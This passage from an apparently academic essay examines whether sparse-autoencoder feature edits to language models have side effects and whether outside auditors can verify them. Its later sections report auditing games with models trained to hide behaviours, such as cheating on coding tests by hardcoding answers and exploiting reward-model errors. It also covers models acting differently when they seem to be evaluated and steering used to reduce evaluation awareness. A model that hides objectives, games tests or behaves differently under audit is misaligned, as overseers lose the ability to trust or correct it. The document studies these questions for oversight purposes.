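Editing a feature can change other things even if the feature holds one whole concept. The intended effect of an edit is the change that its label names, such as less flattery. Any other change is a side effect, whether it is harmful, harmless or welcome. A common side effect is a loss of general ability, where the model gets worse at ordinary tasks unrelated to the label, such as arithmetic or exam questions. Premise 4 holds if an edit has its intended effect and few side effects.

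Whether a change in behavior counts as a side effect depends on how the log entry describes the edit. An engineer who strengthened the "environment" feature to get greener advice would also have changed how often Llama betrayed its partner in the investment game.

### Why one push moves many features

A feature's value depends on the product of its encoder weights eᵢ and the activations x. If a developer adds a direction d at strength w, the product becomes

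eᵢ · (x + w·d) = eᵢ · x + w·(eᵢ · d)

The last term is zero only if eᵢ and d are at right angles. Otherwise the edit also changes the feature, by an amount that grows with the edit's strength and with the overlap between the two directions.

In the toy autoencoder from the first section, the activations are (3.2, 4.1) and only the third feature is active. Its direction is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the directions of the other two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows the values of all three features as a developer strengthens the third.

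| Strength w | Activations | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.2, 4.1) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | (3.8, 4.9) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | (4.4, 5.7) | 0 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 4 | (5.6, 7.3) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9 |

At strength 1, the edit appears to activate only the feature it names, because the other two have moved but are still below the activation threshold. The second feature becomes active at strength 2, and all three are active at strength 4. A developer who tested only at strength 1 would not know that stronger edits activate the other two.

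Large dictionaries can't avoid such overlaps, because they contain more features than the activations have dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, positive or negative. Adding a feature at strength 10 would therefore move a typical unrelated feature by about 0.16, which is often too little to switch it on. Features whose meanings are related to the added one tend to point in more similar directions, so they move further.

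The effect of an edit also depends on the size of the push relative to the activation vector. Most language models rescale this vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the vector has length 10 and the feature's direction is at right angles to it, a push of 2 followed by rescaling shrinks the original vector to 98% of its former size. A push of 10 shrinks it to 71%, and a push of 50 to 20%. A strong edit therefore weakens everything else the model was representing, whatever the feature means. This is one likely reason strong edits damage general ability.

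Later layers then compute with the changed activations, so side effects can spread further. For small edits, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change in a later feature j as

Δuⱼ ≈ w·(gⱼ · d)

where gⱼ describes how sensitive that feature is to small changes in each direction. Because gⱼ depends on the text the model is processing, the same edit can have different effects in different sentences.

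Duan measured these effects for 300 features in each of four open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. Each edit added a feature at strength 1 to the last token of a passage. One measure, stability, compared the edit's effect on the model's next-word scores in a single passage with its average effect over many passages. A stability of 1 means the effects always lie along the same line. In the final tests, stability was between 0.80 and 0.88 for the smallest model, Pythia 70M, but about 0.2 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In those two models, no short description of an edit's effect could fit every passage well. The models had different kinds of dictionaries, so the difference in stability may not be due to their size.

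The other measure was the number of features in a later layer that moved noticeably, relative to the edit's effect on the output. In GPT-2, editing features with close neighbours in the dictionary tended to move more of the later features, as expected from their geometry. Duan used such statistics to predict which features would be cleanest to edit before editing any. In Llama, the features predicted to be cleaner moved about a quarter fewer other features than those predicted to be less clean, but their effects were no more stable. The most useful statistic differed between models, so a developer would have to repeat this analysis for each model and dictionary.

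Developers can also change the steering direction to reduce side effects. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) learned how different steering directions affect the features in the text a model then writes. They used this to build directions meant to raise one chosen feature and disturb the others as little as possible. Such a direction doesn't match any entry in the dictionary, and the feature number would identify only the target, so a log would have to include all the numbers that make up the direction.

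### Effects on subjects the label leaves out

Moving other features matters mainly if it changes what the model writes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. They gave the model two tests of general ability, a test of nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

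Between −5 and 5, none of the 29 features had much effect on general ability. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. This is encouraging, because it means that a developer can find a range of strengths that leaves general ability mostly intact. But several edits had unexpected effects even within that range:

- Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A compliance officer would probably have expected bias to fall, and would have had no reason to ask about age.
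- Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%.
- Raising a feature for political neutrality increased anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. An even split is a reasonable idea of neutrality, but a reader of the log might not expect neutrality to make one side's answers more common.

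A feature called "Multiple perspectives and balance" did better. At strength 5, it lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

Anthropic studied only 29 of millions of features. It estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. The edits affected how the model processed the question as well as how it answered, which may have added side effects that a more careful edit would avoid. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt had similar side effects, so feature edits may be no worse than prompts in this respect, but naming a feature doesn't reduce the side effects of editing it.

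*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safety behaviour.

### Better refusals and worse arithmetic

A safety edit can also make a model less useful. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse requests. They fixed the feature's activation at 10 or 12 and compared the edited model with the unedited one and with the use of a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety before answering.

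| Measure | No edit | System prompt | Fixed at 10 | Fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Exam questions answered correctly (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The intended effect is large, and the edit also made attacks spread over several messages less successful. Some extra refusals of harmless requests are unsurprising. The losses on exams and maths are more surprising, and nobody would have expected them from an entry reading "refusal, increased". O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the model refused a test question, yet its exam scores fell in every subject group, and it chose answer C far more often than any other. At the higher setting, it scored 36% on questions where guessing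 would score 25%.

To test whether refusal caused the damage, the researchers strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could reduce accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of editing rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, holding a refusal feature at 2.5 also raised refusals of harmful requests, from 60% to 80%, and lowered the maths score from 79% to 61%.

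O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small dictionary for an early layer, and a larger one might contain more precise features. They also suggest making the edit only when a separate classifier flags a request as possibly harmful. Most ordinary conversations would then run on the unedited model, which should avoid much of the damage. The log would have to specify the classifier and its threshold, since these would determine which requests went to the edited model.

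*CorrSteer* (2025) describes a gentler method. It picks features whose activity during answering correlates with success on a task, and adds each at its average value in successful answers. This keeps the added amounts close to values that occur naturally. The table shows what happened to Gemma-2 2B as the researchers scaled a refusal edit up and down from its default strength of 1.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Exam score (MMLU) |
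|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Up to the default strength, the edit barely lowered the model's exam score, though the model refused many more harmless requests. At twice the default, the model refused far fewer harmful requests than it had without the edit, so the log entry "refusal, increased" would have been false. The exam score fell by only about two points, so a developer who relied on the exam as a general check could have missed the failure.

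### How feature edits compare with prompts and fine-tuning

Side effects count against feature edits only if developers have cleaner alternatives. *CorrSteer* compares its method with fine-tuning by a side effect ratio:

SER = answers that changed and became wrong / all answers that changed

On the exam questions, its feature edits and fine-tuning raised Gemma's accuracy by similar amounts, to 55.5% and 55.8%. The feature edits changed 879 answers and spoiled 21% of those, or about 185. Fine-tuning changed 2,724 and spoiled 41%, or about 1,100. This is good evidence that feature edits can have fewer unintended effects than fine-tuning.

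However, the ratio covers only answers within one test, so it doesn't measure changes elsewhere. In a separate experiment, features chosen for the exam questions also raised the model's score on a test of social bias by 4.9 points. That side effect is welcome, but a reader of the log would not have expected it from an edit meant to improve exam performance. The version of the method in this comparison also edits one feature in every layer, so its log entry would list about 25 names rather than one.

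Prompting is a harder competitor. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of getting two Gemma 2 models to bring a given concept into their answers. They took 500 concepts from feature labels for each of four places in the models. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and reading fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

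score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of its three components is zero, so an edit can't score well by forcing in the concept while ignoring the user's question. The researchers chose each steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

Prompting did best, fine-tuning came next, and steering with autoencoder features was not competitive. *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, a master's thesis (Gerlach, 2026), reproduces figures for layer 31 of the larger model, where prompting averaged 1.07 and feature steering 0.14. An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero for including the concept, addressing the instruction or reading acceptably, so at most 14% of the steered answers met all three criteria, compared with at least 54% of the prompted ones.

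Many of those features may have been poor choices, since the benchmark relied on their automatic labels. *Steering LLMs?* partly rebuts the benchmark on these grounds. Steering came close to the benchmark's score for a common form of fine-tuning when features were matched to human-written tags and each was given its own strength, but it still fell short of prompting. The paper suggests that the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That may explain the result, but a company that wants a chatbot to change the subject without making its answers worse still has a practical reason to use a prompt.

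Gerlach's own method scored 0.35 on the same test. It combines several features for each concept and has a judge model inspect the words each feature promotes before accepting it. The thesis also shows how inspection can reduce a side effect. A direction for positive sentiment, made from restaurant reviews without an autoencoder, brought food into unrelated answers. A letter to the writer's parents thanked them for delicious meals, and a description of a meaningful life became a recipe. Gerlach then built a second direction from features and told the judge to reject any that concerned food. The letter no longer mentioned meals, but the answer about a meaningful life included an odd remark about the phrase "highly recommend", which seems to be another trace of the reviews.

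A developer can notice "delicious" in a list of promoted words and remove the feature responsible, which is a real advantage of named features. But the evidence in Gerlach's thesis is a few sample answers. Gerlach checked quality mainly through fluency and relevance, and acknowledges that small losses of general ability could have gone unnoticed.

### Readable parts that have little influence

The appeal of named edits rests partly on the hope that features people can understand are also good controls. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this by training 90 autoencoders for three models. They scored each autoencoder on how well a judge model could use its labels to predict when features would be active, and on how well its features steered the model in the AxBench test. Then they compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

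τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The rank correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and how well it worked for steering was about 0.30. Assuming no ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among autoencoders with few active features per token and disappeared among those with many.

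Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. Steering with these features worked about 53% better than with features chosen by the best earlier criterion, but an autoencoder's interpretability score no longer had any clear relationship with its steering performance. A developer therefore can't cite a good interpretability score as evidence that edits made with an autoencoder will work. The study compares whole autoencoders, so a clear label might still help in choosing between two features in the same one.

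Gerlach found a similar gap for single features. Each AxBench concept comes from the label of a particular feature. Gerlach's method selects features for producing each concept, partly by the words they promote, and its selections included the labelled feature for only 31 of the 500 concepts. The method is an imperfect test of what a feature does, but the result is consistent with the weak output scores of automatic labels.

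Even when an edit works, changing its strength can fail to adjust its effect gradually. When Gerlach steered models towards six emotions, a classifier rated most answers as either almost free of the emotion or full of it. Increasing the strength mainly raised the share of answers that were full of it. A log entry such as "joy, slightly increased" could therefore mean that most customers noticed nothing while a few received extremely cheerful replies. The classifier may exaggerate the split, although Gerlach saw much the same pattern when reading the answers.

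A negotiation experiment shows that something readable may have almost no influence. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, studied written statements of belief rather than internal features. Two campers divide food, water and firewood, and each has a private ranking of the three. A "teacher" system estimates the probability of each of the six possible rankings for the other camper and uses these probabilities to choose its offers. Cui and Lin trained a language model to imitate the teacher by writing out the probabilities and then its action.

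The written beliefs remained fairly accurate. The trained model had an error score of 0.114, compared with 0.085 for the teacher and 0.139 for assigning equal probabilities to all six orders. But the beliefs had lost most of their influence on the model's actions. Replacing the model's stated belief with the correct one changed its action on only 1.5% of turns, and replacing it with a wrong one changed the action on 1.8%. A model trained without any belief statements made slightly better decisions about accepting offers.

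An auditor reading these statements would have learned a lot about what the model could infer, but little about why it accepted or rejected an offer. Cui and Lin discovered the problem only by changing the beliefs and observing what happened. Every feature edit is already an intervention of this kind, so a developer can measure the output before and after the edit to check whether the feature matters, instead of assuming it does.

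### Controls for a claim of containment

A developer who claims that an edit changed flattery and little else needs four controls:

1. An unsteered baseline. The developer should run the same tests on the unedited model, instead of comparing two steered versions as the 28-point figure for good faith did.
2. Random directions of equal size. These show how much of a change would follow from any push of that length. Without them, nobody can tell whether the small shifts from the "trust" feature had anything to do with trust.
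3. Several strengths. The tests should cover the strength in use and values on either side of it, since the refusal edit in *CorrSteer* reversed between 1.5 and 2 times its default. Ronge and colleagues' examples were similarly fragile.
4. Tests unrelated to the label. These should include general ability, safety and subjects that the label gives no reason to suspect, as age bias was for "Gender bias awareness". *SteeringSafety* (2025) provides a ready-made set that measures how steering for one purpose affects nine areas of safety, including refusal, hallucination and bias.

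Suppose a developer subtracts "sycophantic praise" and obtains these results, with the last column averaged over 20 random directions.

| Measure | Unsteered | Feature subtracted | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that flatter the user | 30% | 10% | 29% |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 70% | 64% | 65% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 78% | 89% |

The fall in flattery comes from the feature, since pushes in random directions barely affect flattery. The lower exam score comes mostly from the size of the push, so a weaker push might avoid it. The fall in refusals is specific to this feature, so the developer may need to find a different feature. All three changes affect users, so the two losses still matter even though the random directions help explain them. If the developer compared the edited model only with the baseline, they would see both losses but could easily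 choose the wrong remedy.

The random pushes must match the edit in length. If the edit holds a feature at a fixed value, its length changes from token to token, and the pushes must change with it. In a related control, *CorrSteer* steered with randomly chosen features, and exam accuracy fell to 6.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which shows that the choice of features mattered.

Even with all four controls, a developer can't establish that an edit has no side effects. If an edit causes a serious failure in one reply out of 1,000, a test with 300 prompts will miss it about 74% of the time. The developer can only claim that particular tests found no change above a certain size, which is narrower than "changed nothing else" but can be checked by someone else.

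### Where premise 4 holds

Premise 4 is false as a general rule. In experiments on several models, strengthening a single named feature changed answers on other subjects, lowered exam scores or made the model refuse harmless requests. Most of these models were small, and edits to today's largest models could have fewer or more side effects. But directions overlap because there are more features than dimensions, so the overlap will persist in larger models unless their dictionaries of features stay small.

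Some edits can still come close to doing only what their labels say. Anthropic's range of safe strengths and *CorrSteer*'s low side effect ratio both suggest that a moderate push along a well-chosen feature can leave most answers unchanged. Whether it does depends on the model, the feature, the strength and the kinds of text the model is given, but the label describes only the feature.

The feature's name still helps in planning tests, since it shows which intended effect to measure and which related subjects to check first. It is much less useful for ruling out side effects. The strong conclusion holds only if a regulator can infer from the name what side effects the edit has, if any, and at present only measurements can show that.

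## Whether an outside party can check the claim

If only measurements can show what an edit did, a regulator needs to know who made those measurements. Premise 5 requires that an independent party be able to test premises 1 to 4 without relying on the developer's account. How much that party can test depends on what the developer lets it see and run.

### What each level of access allows

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a scale of access from earlier work on AI audits. At the first level, auditors send prompts to a model and read its outputs. At the second, they also get documents, such as descriptions of the model's design and training data. At the third, they get partial access to internals (activations or internal logs), usually under a confidentiality agreement or inside a secure computing environment. At the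 fourth, they get full access to the weights, the training data and the training process. A fifth level is for state bodies with legal powers of inspection, as in China.

The scale was not made for feature edits, but it is easy to apply to one, such as subtracting "sycophantic praise".

| Access | 1: the edit is as recorded | 2: the label is true | 3: one whole concept | 4: few side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
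| Outputs only | No | Output fit only | Only if flattery visibly remains | Yes, if both versions are available |
| Documents | Gaps and contradictions only | Developer's evidence only | Developer's evidence only | Developer's evidence only |
| Partial internals | Yes, for temporary edits | Yes | Partly, with probes | Yes, including which other features moved |
| Full weights and the dictionary | Yes | Yes | As far as current methods allow | Yes, at any strength and with random directions |

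Outputs can show what an edit changed if the auditor can query the model both with and without it. The auditor can send the same 1,000 prompts to both versions and count flattering replies, wrong answers and refusals. With access to only the edited model, the auditor has no baseline for those counts.

The model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, that gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An audit could therefore understate how reckless an edit has made a model with ordinary customers.

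An outside party can find an error by reading documents, without access to the model. Anyone who reads the whole good-faith paper can see that its main text and appendix give opposite results, but can't tell which is right.

With partial internals, an auditor can check the arithmetic of a temporary edit directly. The auditor runs the same text with the edit off and on, reads the activations at the edited layer and subtracts. In the toy example, this gives

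(4.4, 5.7) − (3.2, 4.1) = (1.2, 1.6) = 2 · (0.6, 0.8)

which recovers both the direction and the strength. If they match the dictionary and the log, premise 1 holds for that text, whatever anyone has called the feature.

An auditor with the full weights can vary the strength of the edit, test random directions, and look for flattery that the edit missed. Without the developer's dictionary, though, the auditor would have to train another, which may not contain the same feature.

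None of these levels includes access to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. For a feature edit, an engineer could tell auditors how many other features the team tried and why it rejected them, details the log may omit.

### The audit gap

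Many rules already call for evidence that outsiders can't check. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and international recommendations. Seventeen of them are new national or international instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are there for comparison. For each instrument i, the paper estimates two levels of access:

- Aᵢ is the level that the instrument's accepted evidence assumes.
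- Vᵢ is the level that outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

The "audit gap" is the amount by which Vᵢ falls below Aᵢ. Every instrument had a gap for at least one kind of claim it covers. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to having none, because it mostly concerns properties such as robustness and bias, which auditors can test from outputs.

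Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for cases where an independent party can't reproduce the check of a safety claim under comparable conditions, or where the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim. The claim may still be true. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same outputs as one that never had it, so output tests can't distinguish them.

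By this reasoning, the access an auditor needs depends on the wording of the log. An auditor can test "Flattery, decreased" with prompts because it is a claim about outputs. Prompts can't establish "Deception, removed", however many honest answers the model gives, because it is a claim that something is absent from the model itself.

The paper concludes that interpretability is necessary for claims of absence but not yet sufficient, and cites several poor results for sparse autoencoders. It proposes a trial in which an outside verifier would reproduce three kinds of evidence inside a secure environment:

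- a linear probe for the property in question;
- activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input to find out which parts of the model matter;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

The verifier would publish the outcome even if it failed to reproduce the evidence. According to the paper, some of this is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. The three kinds of evidence do not include named features.

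This is a position paper, and both authors work for Lexsi Labs, an AI company that may have a commercial interest in what evidence regulators demand. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

The ratings also don't always reflect access. California's SB 53 accepts developers' own tests and documents, the lightest kinds of evidence on the scale, but it gets the worst rating because, according to the paper, such evidence can't establish the absence of catastrophic risks. That is a fair criticism of the law, but giving auditors more access would close this gap between claim and evidence only if they had methods that could use that access.

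### Whether names help their readers

Even with full access, an auditor needs features that are informative. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether named features help people understand how a model changes. They trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran transcripts of its games through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and used a public dictionary of that model's features to find those that became more or less active over the course of Qwen's training. A language model turned these into hypotheses, such as that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona. Some hypotheses came from single features and others from groups of related ones.

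In the first user study, three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses yes or no, without knowing their source.

| Source of the hypothesis | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries written by a language model | 90% | 86% |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% |

The second study tested whether the hypotheses helped 32 participants judge which of two short passages came from later in training. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Of the 12 hypotheses that came from features, seven raised accuracy and five lowered it. The best, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised it to 100%, and the worst, about negotiating in foreign languages, lowered it to 20%. Only one of the six hypotheses that came from summaries raised accuracy, although the experts had rated that kind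 most helpful.

Yan and colleagues conclude that features which seem helpful may be "worse than useless" to people. For example, participants given the foreign-language hypothesis were looking for foreign language, but several of the pairs contained none. AI judges given a similar hypothesis did much better, at least on passages chosen to show the behaviour.

The study is small, with 277 responses, or about 15 per hypothesis including responses given without the hypothesis. A few lucky guesses could have changed any single result substantially. Every reported gain or loss is also measured from the same 48% baseline, although some pairs may have been harder than others. Still, the contrast between the ratings and the results is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's opinion that labels are clear as evidence that they are useful.

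*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used AI readers in a larger test of whether labelled features help predict how a change will affect a model's behaviour. If the labels don't help with this, they are only a convenience. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". A reader saw the original conversation and estimated the probability that such a change would make a large difference.

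Some readers could also look up the most active features, with their Neuronpedia labels, at chosen points in the conversation. The score is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a change that mattered than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reader | Conversation only | With labelled features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
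| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 |

The labels helped none of the three models, and they made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more lookups didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions. When the features changed Opus's answer, they moved it towards "no effect" about three times in four, which would be a bad tendency in anyone checking an edit for side effects.

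Karvonen and colleagues tested changes to prompts, not feature edits, and their readers could look at features but not alter them. Unlike an auditor who can switch an edit on and off, a regulator who has only the log has to predict the edit's effects from labels.

No study appears to have tested whether feature labels make readers overconfident. The nearest evidence concerns the explanations that AI systems give for their answers. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people classified news articles before and after seeing an explanation from a GPT model. The explanations raised participants' confidence whether or not the model's classification matched the reference label.

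*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that users rated explanations written to support an answer helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. Among the people who found them helpful, the rate of false trust (believing wrong answers) was 42.6%. Users rated explanations that gave both sides helpful less often, at 72.4%, but those who found them helpful were better at spotting wrong answers. A feature label is also one-sided, since it describes only what fits. It is much shorter than the explanations studied, so its effect on readers could be weaker or stronger.

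Auditors need to be careful when using another language model to check labels. Kim and colleagues point out that when models both write and score labels, nothing outside the loop can correct them, and they cite findings that models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. An auditor who reuses the developer's scoring model is therefore not fully independent.

### Tests with planted behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic ran one with human teams in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the hidden objective. Later versions use AI auditors, so researchers can repeat the game many times with different tools.

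Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could name up to ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote varied openings for the target to complete. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

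Named features did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about specific laws. For one of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. It found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts when it could also read named features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. Other tools did better, with success in up to 15 of 16 attempts.

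In another case, the auditor saw the right clue but failed to use it. The model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The auditor saw a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reused the objective from the 2025 game. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. This gave it odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. To win, an AI auditor had to find the motive behind the habits. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They supplied features for individual habits, including adding chocolate, but none for the motive.

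In earlier work, auditors succeeded when their autoencoder was trained on the same data as the target model, including documents about the scoring errors, and failed when it wasn't. An outside auditor who trains an autoencoder on public text may therefore lack the feature that would reveal the problem.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a new tool that describes activations in free text instead of picking from a fixed dictionary. One copy of the model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from it. Auditors with this tool but no training data still succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors who had only other tools. The descriptions also sometimes include invented details.

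These games are harder than checking the intended effect of a feature edit, because the players have to guess what is wrong with a model, while an auditor who reads "sycophantic praise, decreased" already knows what to measure. But the log contains no hint of unlisted side effects, so an auditor looking for those is in much the same position as the players. The results suggest that varied prompts will find more of them than a list of active features will.

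### Edits during developers' own safety tests

The steering that developers do before releasing a model is probably the closest thing to a regulated feature edit. Developers describe this in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) report using interpretability tools on questions that have no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

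Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one edit from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so weakening the suspicion and testing again is useful. For this edit, Anthropic used the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those on a matched prompt, rather than a direction from a dictionary. The name "evaluation awareness" therefore describes how the researchers made the direction, which is easier to verify than a label that a language model has guessed from examples, but the name doesn't guarantee what the direction does.

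The published account includes the purpose of the edit, the method and the strengths. Anthropic applied the edit at every layer and increased its strength in steps from zero to 0.1 times the average length of the activations in the middle layer. The model generally remained coherent around that limit. On six of nine safety tests, the model showed almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the awareness the model expressed and the awareness the new tool detected. In a separate experiment on six tests, steering in the opposite direction increased the detected awareness.

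The account covers an unsteered baseline and steering at several strengths in both directions, which is much more detail than a one-line log entry. Outsiders can't repeat these tests on Opus 4.6 because its weights are not public. Anthropic has released code and trained versions of the tool for open models, so others can test the method on those. Success there would make the Opus results more believable but wouldn't confirm them.

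Access of this kind could widen. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish. Critics told Krywko that auditors who share an office with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The critics also objected to Anthropic's plan to reserve the right to redact proprietary information, although Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. A feature's direction and the dictionary it comes from could easily count as proprietary, and without them readers of the published report couldn't repeat the edit.

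### When a hosted tool goes away

An edit that outsiders can check today may be impossible to check later. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a November 2024 post, promoted a service that let developers change features in a hosted model as easily as they would try a new prompt. A company could adjust features for each user instead of maintaining separate prompts for ten customer groups, or offer bigger discounts only when the model detected an angry customer. Goodfire had retired the service by February 2026.

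Suppose a retailer used the service in 2025 and logged each feature's name, number and strength. In 2027 a customer complains that the chatbot offered worse discounts to people who wrote politely. An auditor can still see from the log which features the retailer changed, but may get no response when sending the same instructions to the service.

An auditor may be able to recover the record in this case, because Goodfire also openly released sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, which Sheshadri and colleagues used in their tests. The auditor would first have to establish that the numbers in the log refer to the same features in the open release, and that the service applied strengths by a known formula. If Goodfire had never released the autoencoders, an outside auditor would have no way to look up which features the numbers refer to.

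Prompts have a similar problem, since nobody can rerun one on a model that its developer has withdrawn. But an auditor can still read the prompt and try it on another model, which isn't possible with a feature number. A company that relies on someone else's service should therefore get a copy of the feature's direction while the service is running.

### The case from banking

Tatsat and Shater (2026), both at Barclays, make a more favourable case. Their paper *Beyond the black box*, published by Risk.net in September 2026, argues for using interpretability on language models in finance. An earlier version, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), contrasts interpretability with methods that change a model's input and observe the output. Those methods can find biases and weaknesses but reveal little about the model's internal structure. Sparse autoencoders supply features that a bank could use to correct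 a bias, steer a model or trace a fault to a concept. The paper considers this especially important in finance and policy, where trust and accountability need more than surface explanations.

For example, a bank that runs an open model on its own computers holds the weights and can keep the feature dictionary, and its supervisor can ask to inspect both. If the bank weakens a feature to correct a bias in how a chatbot describes loans, the supervisor's experts could repeat the edit, vary its strength and compare the answers given to different groups of customers. The named feature gives them something specific to test and a reason to ask certain questions first.

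The argument is weaker for a bank that rents a closed model, because neither the bank nor its supervisor can look inside it and both depend on the developer. Even with full access, the supervisor would assess bias by comparing the model's answers, a kind of test the paper describes as limited.

### Open and closed models

Premise 5 can hold today for an open model with a public dictionary. A competent outsider can repeat the edit, test the label and look for side effects, as Ronge and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. The premise mostly fails for the closed models that most people use, because outsiders usually can't see the activations or run the edit, and may not be able to query the unedited model.

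Unlike premises 2, 3 and 4, this one is largely up to the developer. A company could give auditors access to both the unedited and edited models without revealing its weights or its dictionary. Auditors could then measure the intended effect and many side effects. They would need access to activations to confirm that the company had made the edit it recorded. To check whether part of a concept remained in the model after the company reported removing its feature, they would need the weights or a way to run their own edits.

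## What an audit record for a feature edit should contain

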